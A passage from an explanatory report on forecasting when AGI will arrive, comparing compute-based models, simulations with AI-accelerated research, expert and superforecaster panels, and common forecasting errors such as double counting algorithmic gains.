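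Some evidence about research judgment also comes from Anthropic, which compared Claude's decisions about how to proceed in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. On software optimization tests, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours, but they still fail most complex debugging problems.

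These figures show that AI does far more of the work than it did a year earlier, but not how much faster algorithms are improving. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, particularly if researchers then wait longer for chips. Technical workers in a METR survey also reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's fourfold figure. In one of the few measured effects on training itself, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, cut the training time of the company's language models by only 1% in 2025.

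Laboratories could provide much better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper method of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the staff alone brought almost no gain, AI systems working as researchers would not help much without more chips.

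### What the dispute is worth in years

In the previous section's example, training reaches 2e29 FLOP in mid-2030 and AGI needs 50 times more. Suppose spending then stops growing, but better chips still raise training and experiment compute 1.49-fold a year. The table shows when better chips and algorithms together would close the gap, and so how much it could matter whether algorithmic research needs more hardware.

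| What determines algorithmic progress | Gain in algorithms per year | Gain in effective compute per year | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute alone | 1.5x | 2.2x | Spring 2035 |
| The past rate, whatever happens to compute | 3x | 4.5x | Early 2033 |
| AI researchers, who do three years' work in one | 27x | 40x | Summer 2031 |

The top row assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate as experiment compute grows, in line with returns of about 1. This is probably too pessimistic, because horizons have recently grown faster than the compute figures explain. The middle row leaves out all the evidence that laboratories need chips for research. Unless AI systems contribute heavily to research, a date between those two rows is most plausible. The bottom row requires AI to overcome the shortage of experiments as well as the shortage of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report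 that in August 2025 the median expert gave a 20% probability to a threefold acceleration in effective compute by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The laboratories' 2026 reports are a reason to raise those probabilities, though by an unknown amount.

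## Combining the limits into a forecast

By mid-2030, the 2e29 FLOP run could equal about 1.6e31 FLOP in 2026 terms, while AGI might need anywhere from 1e28 to 1e34 FLOP. The earlier estimates therefore give probabilities for different years rather than a single date. Forecasters calculate them in several ways, and most of their central dates fall between the late 2020s and 2050.

### The requirement against what developers can afford

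Epoch AI's 2023 interactive model uses the basic inequality to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. In each of many simulations, it draws a requirement from the Direct Approach's range, along with growth rates for spending, chips and algorithms. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of simulations in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then.

The model also limits how far the trends can go. It starts with a training run that costs $61 million in 2023 and caps the cost of a run at 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. The median limit on total gains from algorithms is about 160,000-fold. With the default settings, the median date is 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2025 and 2084. The probability is 57% by 2030 but only 91% by 2100, because growth levels off below the requirement in some simulations.

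This approach keeps the inputs separate, so a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and see how the forecast changes. But the result depends heavily on the estimated compute requirement, which came partly from a staff poll. The range of estimates also has to exclude amounts of compute that developers have already used without producing transformative AI. Epoch AI adjusted for this when the largest training runs were around 1e25 FLOP. Training Grok 4 has since taken about 50 times as much compute, so rerunning the forecast today should give later dates for any given growth rates.

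The model also assumes that spending grows whether or not AI earns money, and that better AI does not speed up research. Epoch AI warns that extrapolations of this kind can overstate the chance of very long timelines.

### AGI by about 2030, or much later

Another approach starts from the slowdown that many forecasters expect around 2030. The supply of money, chips, power and researchers may become harder to expand between about 2028 and 2032. For example, OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and it cannot repeat that tenfold growth many times. On this argument, AGI will arrive either by about 2030, while these inputs are still growing quickly, or much later.

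How much later depends on how far away AGI is when the slowdown begins:

years remaining = ln(gap) ÷ ln(hardware growth × algorithmic growth)

Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times more effective compute than exists when hardware growth slows. For comparison, Genewein and colleagues expect effective compute to grow about that much by the end of this decade if nothing blocks it. The table also shows a smaller and a larger gap.

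| Gap in effective compute | Hardware 5x a year, algorithms 3x | Hardware 1.5x, algorithms 3x | Hardware 1.5x, algorithms 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 0.9 years | 1.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1,000x | 2.6 years | 4.6 years | 8.5 years |
| 100,000x | 4.3 years | 7.7 years | 14.2 years |

With a gap of 1,000x, slower hardware growth adds two years to the forecast. If algorithmic progress also slows because laboratories have fewer new chips for experiments, that adds almost four more years. The forecast therefore depends at least as much on how the hardware slowdown affects algorithmic progress as on the slowdown itself.

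Nobody knows how large the gap is, but we can assign probabilities to a range of possible compute requirements. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AGI would require between 1e28 and 1e34 FLOP with 2026 methods, and that each factor of ten in that range gets 15%. The other 10% covers the possibility that these methods need more than 1e34 FLOP or never reach AGI.

Going from the 2.5e27 FLOP record implied for mid-2026 to the equivalent of 1.6e31 FLOP in mid-2030 means effective compute grows about ninefold a year. That is almost one order of magnitude, which adds about 14 percentage points to the probability of AGI each year. If hardware and algorithms then each grow only 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows by about a third of an order of magnitude a year, which adds about five points.

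| Enough effective compute for AGI | 10% outside the range | 30% outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-2030 | 48% | 37% |
| By mid-2036, if hardware and algorithms both slow to 1.5x | 80% | 62% |
| By mid-2036, if only hardware slows | 90% | 70% |

The probability is concentrated before the slowdown because that is when developers test possible requirements fastest. A developer with enough compute might still lack the right data or training method, so these are not estimates of when AGI will arrive. The even spread is also a simplifying assumption, and a forecaster who thinks high requirements are more likely would get lower numbers in every row.

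The calculation supports the first half of the argument better than the second. Even if hardware and algorithms both slow in 2030, effective compute passes the top of the range in 2038, which is too soon to count as "much later". The wait would be long only if something else held AGI back, such as a compute requirement above 1e34 FLOP or a missing method. If 2030 passed without AGI, the probability of such an obstacle would rise from 10% to 19% in the first column, because many of the easier possibilities would have been ruled out.

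### Simulations with feedback

Unlike the two previous approaches, Tom Davidson's 2023 model includes AI speeding up its own development. It divides AI research, on both software and hardware, into many tasks, and estimates how much more effective compute an AI needs to do all of them than to do 20% of them. The compute requirement for doing all the tasks comes from the same approach as Cotra's anchors. In the model, as AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster.

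The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the model gave 2040 for AGI with Davidson's settings. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he assumed, and updating those inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later Epoch AI model that also simulates the wider economy, gives 2034 with its median settings.

The AI Futures Project instead sets the requirement by extrapolating what AI systems can already do. Its main milestone is the automated coder, which comes well before AGI. In its latest update, from August 2026, the project estimates the effective compute needed for an automated coder from three measures: METR's time horizons, the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers).

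Its three forecasters prefer coding uplift. In the simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that uplift is now 2x, that the doubling time is five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20x. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

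The forecast date does not depend much on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting from that value would require about nine doublings and move the date only to spring 2030. A doubling time of ten months instead of five would cause almost the same delay.

All three measures give similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the settings for each, and all three rely on the same model of compute and research. With one forecaster's settings, the full model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowers these to 60% and 80% to allow for things the model leaves out.

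These forecasts have a long tail partly because of hardware. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and research staff grow more slowly in later years, so a small increase in difficulty can mean a long delay. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, gave his timeline a median of mid-2032, a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a 90th percentile of 2085.

Simulations can represent effects that a simple trend cannot, but they need many numbers that nobody has measured. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model. Changing one of them, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

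Kwa's own model has eight parameters. It assumes that the leading developer's compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which annual growth gradually slows from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold by 2058. If AI can do a share f of research tasks, human researchers concentrate on the rest, which multiplies their effective labor by 1 ÷ (1 − f), or a hundredfold at 99% automation.

Research also needs compute, so the gain in labor has a much smaller effect on progress. With an exponent of 0.2 on labor, within the range Kwa considers, a hundredfold gain speeds up research only about 2.5-fold. The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is still 2032. AI never automates all of the research in the model, but the 2032 date depends on the assumption that compute keeps growing rapidly until about 2030.

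Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it, and those exceptions are broad. His example of a wall is a slowdown in compute and staffing around 2030, combined with no breakthrough in model design and no useful new way to spend resources. METR describes his model's settings as basically educated guesses, and Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the work.

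### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Project's earlier model shows how a simulation can go wrong. It accompanied AI 2027, the group's 2025 scenario, and forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder. A physicist who read the code in mid-2025 found problems with the model's assumptions and presentation.

The main objection concerned a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

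4.5 + (4.5 × 0.9) + (4.5 × 0.9²) + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, whatever the starting point. When another reader cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters gave this curve about 40% of the weight.

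The historical data could not justify that choice. METR had only 11 data points at the time, and the critic fitted two different curves to them almost equally well. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months by then.

Running the model's formula for AI's effect on research speed backward also implied that AI progress was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, far more than the 3% to 30% gain that one of the forecasters had estimated. The write-up presented a date extrapolated from benchmark scores, but the simulation used different dates that the forecasters had entered themselves.

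Lifland agreed with some criticisms and promised corrections, but disagreed about the method. The group still thinks the trend should eventually curve upward, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon. The forecasters had acknowledged in 2025 that even such an AI might fail more often on longer tasks, which would keep its measured horizon finite. The critic objected that a person with an enormous but finite amount of time could accomplish a great deal, so there is no reason to expect the horizon to become infinite.

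In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous model had. The project attributed about two years of the five-year difference to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone. The old model had left out the increasing difficulty of finding software improvements, and a bug had exaggerated the help from early AI systems. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and updated estimates of other parameters each added about a year.

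The critique was right that the old model gave weak support for its dates. It did not show that the dates were far off, and the critic offered no alternative forecast. Kwa's finding about the 2028–2049 range suggests that the new model still had the most serious of these problems. The uplift and revenue measures added in August 2026 make the forecast depend less on the shape of that one curve.

### Multiplying the obstacles

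Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) were far more skeptical, putting the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. They listed the steps they considered necessary, from inventing the algorithms to producing enough chips and avoiding a major war. They estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the estimates.

This method makes a forecaster consider obstacles that trend lines leave out, and the arithmetic is valid if the conditional probabilities are right. But differences in those probabilities compound over many steps. Ten steps at 60% each give a 0.6% chance of success, while ten steps at 90% give 35%.

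The most common mistake in combining these limits is to underestimate how much overcoming one raises the chance of overcoming the others. Suppose AGI needs enough money, chips and power, and each has a 50% chance of being available. If the three are independent, the chance of getting them all is 12.5%. But suppose all three depend on AI revenue, which has a 50% chance of growing strongly, but are otherwise independent. If revenue grows strongly, each input has a 90% chance of being available, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each input still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of getting all three is now 36.5%.

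In this example, the correct conditional probabilities are 50% for money, 82% for chips given money, and 89% for power given both. A forecaster who enters about 50% for each step has in effect treated the steps as independent. Lists of steps can also leave out alternative routes. For example, a shortage of human text does not stop a developer that can train on synthetic data.

### What panels expect

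Panels don't need a single model, and their members can allow for political or practical obstacles that are hard to put into an equation. The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Sarma and colleagues report that between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The forecast for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116.

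It is hard to see what researchers could have learned in one year to justify changes of 13 and 48 years. The answers also depend on whether the survey asks for the probability of AGI by a certain year or the year in which it reaches a certain probability. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing effects of this kind can shift a median by 10 to 15 years. The AI Futures Project concludes that most experts have not thought much about AGI forecasting.

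In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI that limits running costs, which accounts for part of the gap between these dates and those of the simulations. In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032, under a definition that requires robotic skill but allows the system to be expensive to run.

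| Forecast | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Transformative AI | Median 2029 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | 2040 |
| GATE | AGI | 2034 |
| METR, 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | Median 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 (one forecaster) |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | Transformative AGI | Under 1% by 2043 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 |
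| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Machines better than people at every task | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI, with a cost limit | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

These forecasts are for different events, so they should not be averaged. A forecast of an automated coder in 2029 and a forecast of AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, in 2040 could both be correct.

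Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved toward earlier dates, and they consider this agreement between independent methods a stronger signal than any single method. The methods are less independent than this implies, because panel members read the compute models and nearly everyone uses the same few data sets on chips, training runs and time horizons.

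### Counting gains twice

Forecasters can easily miss that they are double counting algorithmic progress, because the trend they extend often already includes it. For example, METR's time horizons have grown through more compute, better algorithms and, recently, some help from AI. A forecast that extends this trend and then adds a separate allowance for better algorithms counts the same progress twice.

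The AI Futures Project found a subtler version of this mistake in its own model. The model used recent progress to estimate how much effective compute it takes to lengthen time horizons, but assumed that AI had not yet sped up research. It therefore underestimated how fast effective compute had grown and overestimated how much each increase improved ability. The model then applied this estimate to a forecast in which AI did speed up research, so it predicted the automated coder too early.

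Suppose a forecaster estimates the compute requirement using 2030 methods, but then multiplies a 2030 training run by the 81-fold gain in algorithms since 2026. This counts the gain twice. If effective compute grows 2.25-fold a year after 2030, the mistake makes the forecast date for AGI more than five years too early.

### Treating every limit as fixed

Forecasters can also err in the other direction by assuming that the supply of the scarcest input is fixed. A high price encourages suppliers to produce more and other users to give up their share. For example, doubling all of a large data center's operating expenses, including the power bill, would raise its yearly cost by only about 11%, so a leading developer could afford an increase in electricity prices that many other users could not.

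Higher prices take time to increase supply because turbines and chip factories have long lead times. A shortage that appears in 2029 could therefore delay a training run planned for 2030, but it is a poor reason to rule out a run in 2036. Relieving one shortage may do little if another input is nearly as scarce.

A limit on deployment need not prevent AGI from being built. Chips for 180,000 copies would be far too few to replace most office workers but enough to show that AGI exists. In Burtsev's model of self-improvement, physical limits can similarly restrict how much AI a company deploys without changing whether AI research is self-reinforcing.

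Forecasts that require mass use of AGI, including Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, should count a shortage of chips for deployment as a limit. A forecast of the first AGI should count this shortage only where it affects development, for instance by reducing the revenue that pays for the next training run.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

No forecast of AGI has yet been proven right. Sarma and colleagues call the lack of resolved forecasts a basic weakness of the field because it leaves researchers little to calibrate their methods against. The available evidence on how reliable forecasts are comes from missed dates, forecasts of intermediate steps, and how often forecasters change their minds.

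The oldest compute-based forecasts have a mixed record. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. He moved the date to 2040 in 1999, and the original prediction turned out to be wrong. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has said 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given a 50% chance by 2028 since 2001. The AI Futures Project thinks these predictions have held up surprisingly well compared with others from the time. The comparison is fair, but neither Kurzweil's nor Legg's date has arrived. People are also more likely to remember the early forecasters who now look prescient than those who don't.

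Forecasts of the inputs have more often been too cautious than too optimistic. Superforecasters and experts misjudged spending or chip prices in 2022, and Davidson's model underestimated both compute and algorithmic progress. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Faster growth in inputs does not prove that AGI will come early, though, because AGI could also require more of them than expected.

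AI 2027 has been checked in the most detail. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said the forecast's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Lifland expected a superhuman coder in 2030, while the model gave December 2028. He now thinks his later date looks more accurate, and takes this as a reason to keep adding time for unknown errors in the model.

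In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in its scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario did well on the automation of coding in early 2026 and on the gap between leading American and Chinese models. It did badly on politics and security. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading American laboratories were less secure than the scenario assumed. The group graded its own work, so an outside assessment would be stronger evidence.

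The forecasters also moved their dates later in 2025, then earlier within months. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Good forecasters should change their forecasts in response to evidence, but a date that moves by more than a year in one quarter should have wide error bars.

Some of the evidence they said they would look for has since appeared. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would point to shorter timelines, and that growth of twofold or less would point to longer ones. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. He also thought benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow within a year or two. By spring 2026, time horizons showed no sign of slowing, but METR's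 tests had become too easy to show whether growth had slowed.

### Deliberate pauses

These limits are separate from any decision to slow down. A government might restrict large training runs, or laboratories might agree to wait until they can make their systems safer. The AI Futures Project now gives its forecasts on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Previously it was unclear about this, and its forecasters did not all make the same assumption.

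A forecast that assumes no pause can seem to disagree with an ordinary panel forecast, which allows for one, even when the two are consistent. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2036 without a pause, and a 30% chance of a pause long enough to prevent it. Their overall probability is then 42%, so a panel that answers 42% might hold the same view of the technology.

A pause can also delay AGI by less than its own length. In the earlier example, AGI is 1,000-fold away in effective compute, hardware improves 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, so the wait is 4.6 years. If a two-year pause stops algorithmic progress but companies keep adding chips, the gap is about 440-fold when work resumes and takes another 4.1 years to close. The pause has delayed AGI by about a year and a half. If it also stopped companies from adding chips, the delay would be the full two years, or longer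 if suppliers had closed factories or canceled new ones.
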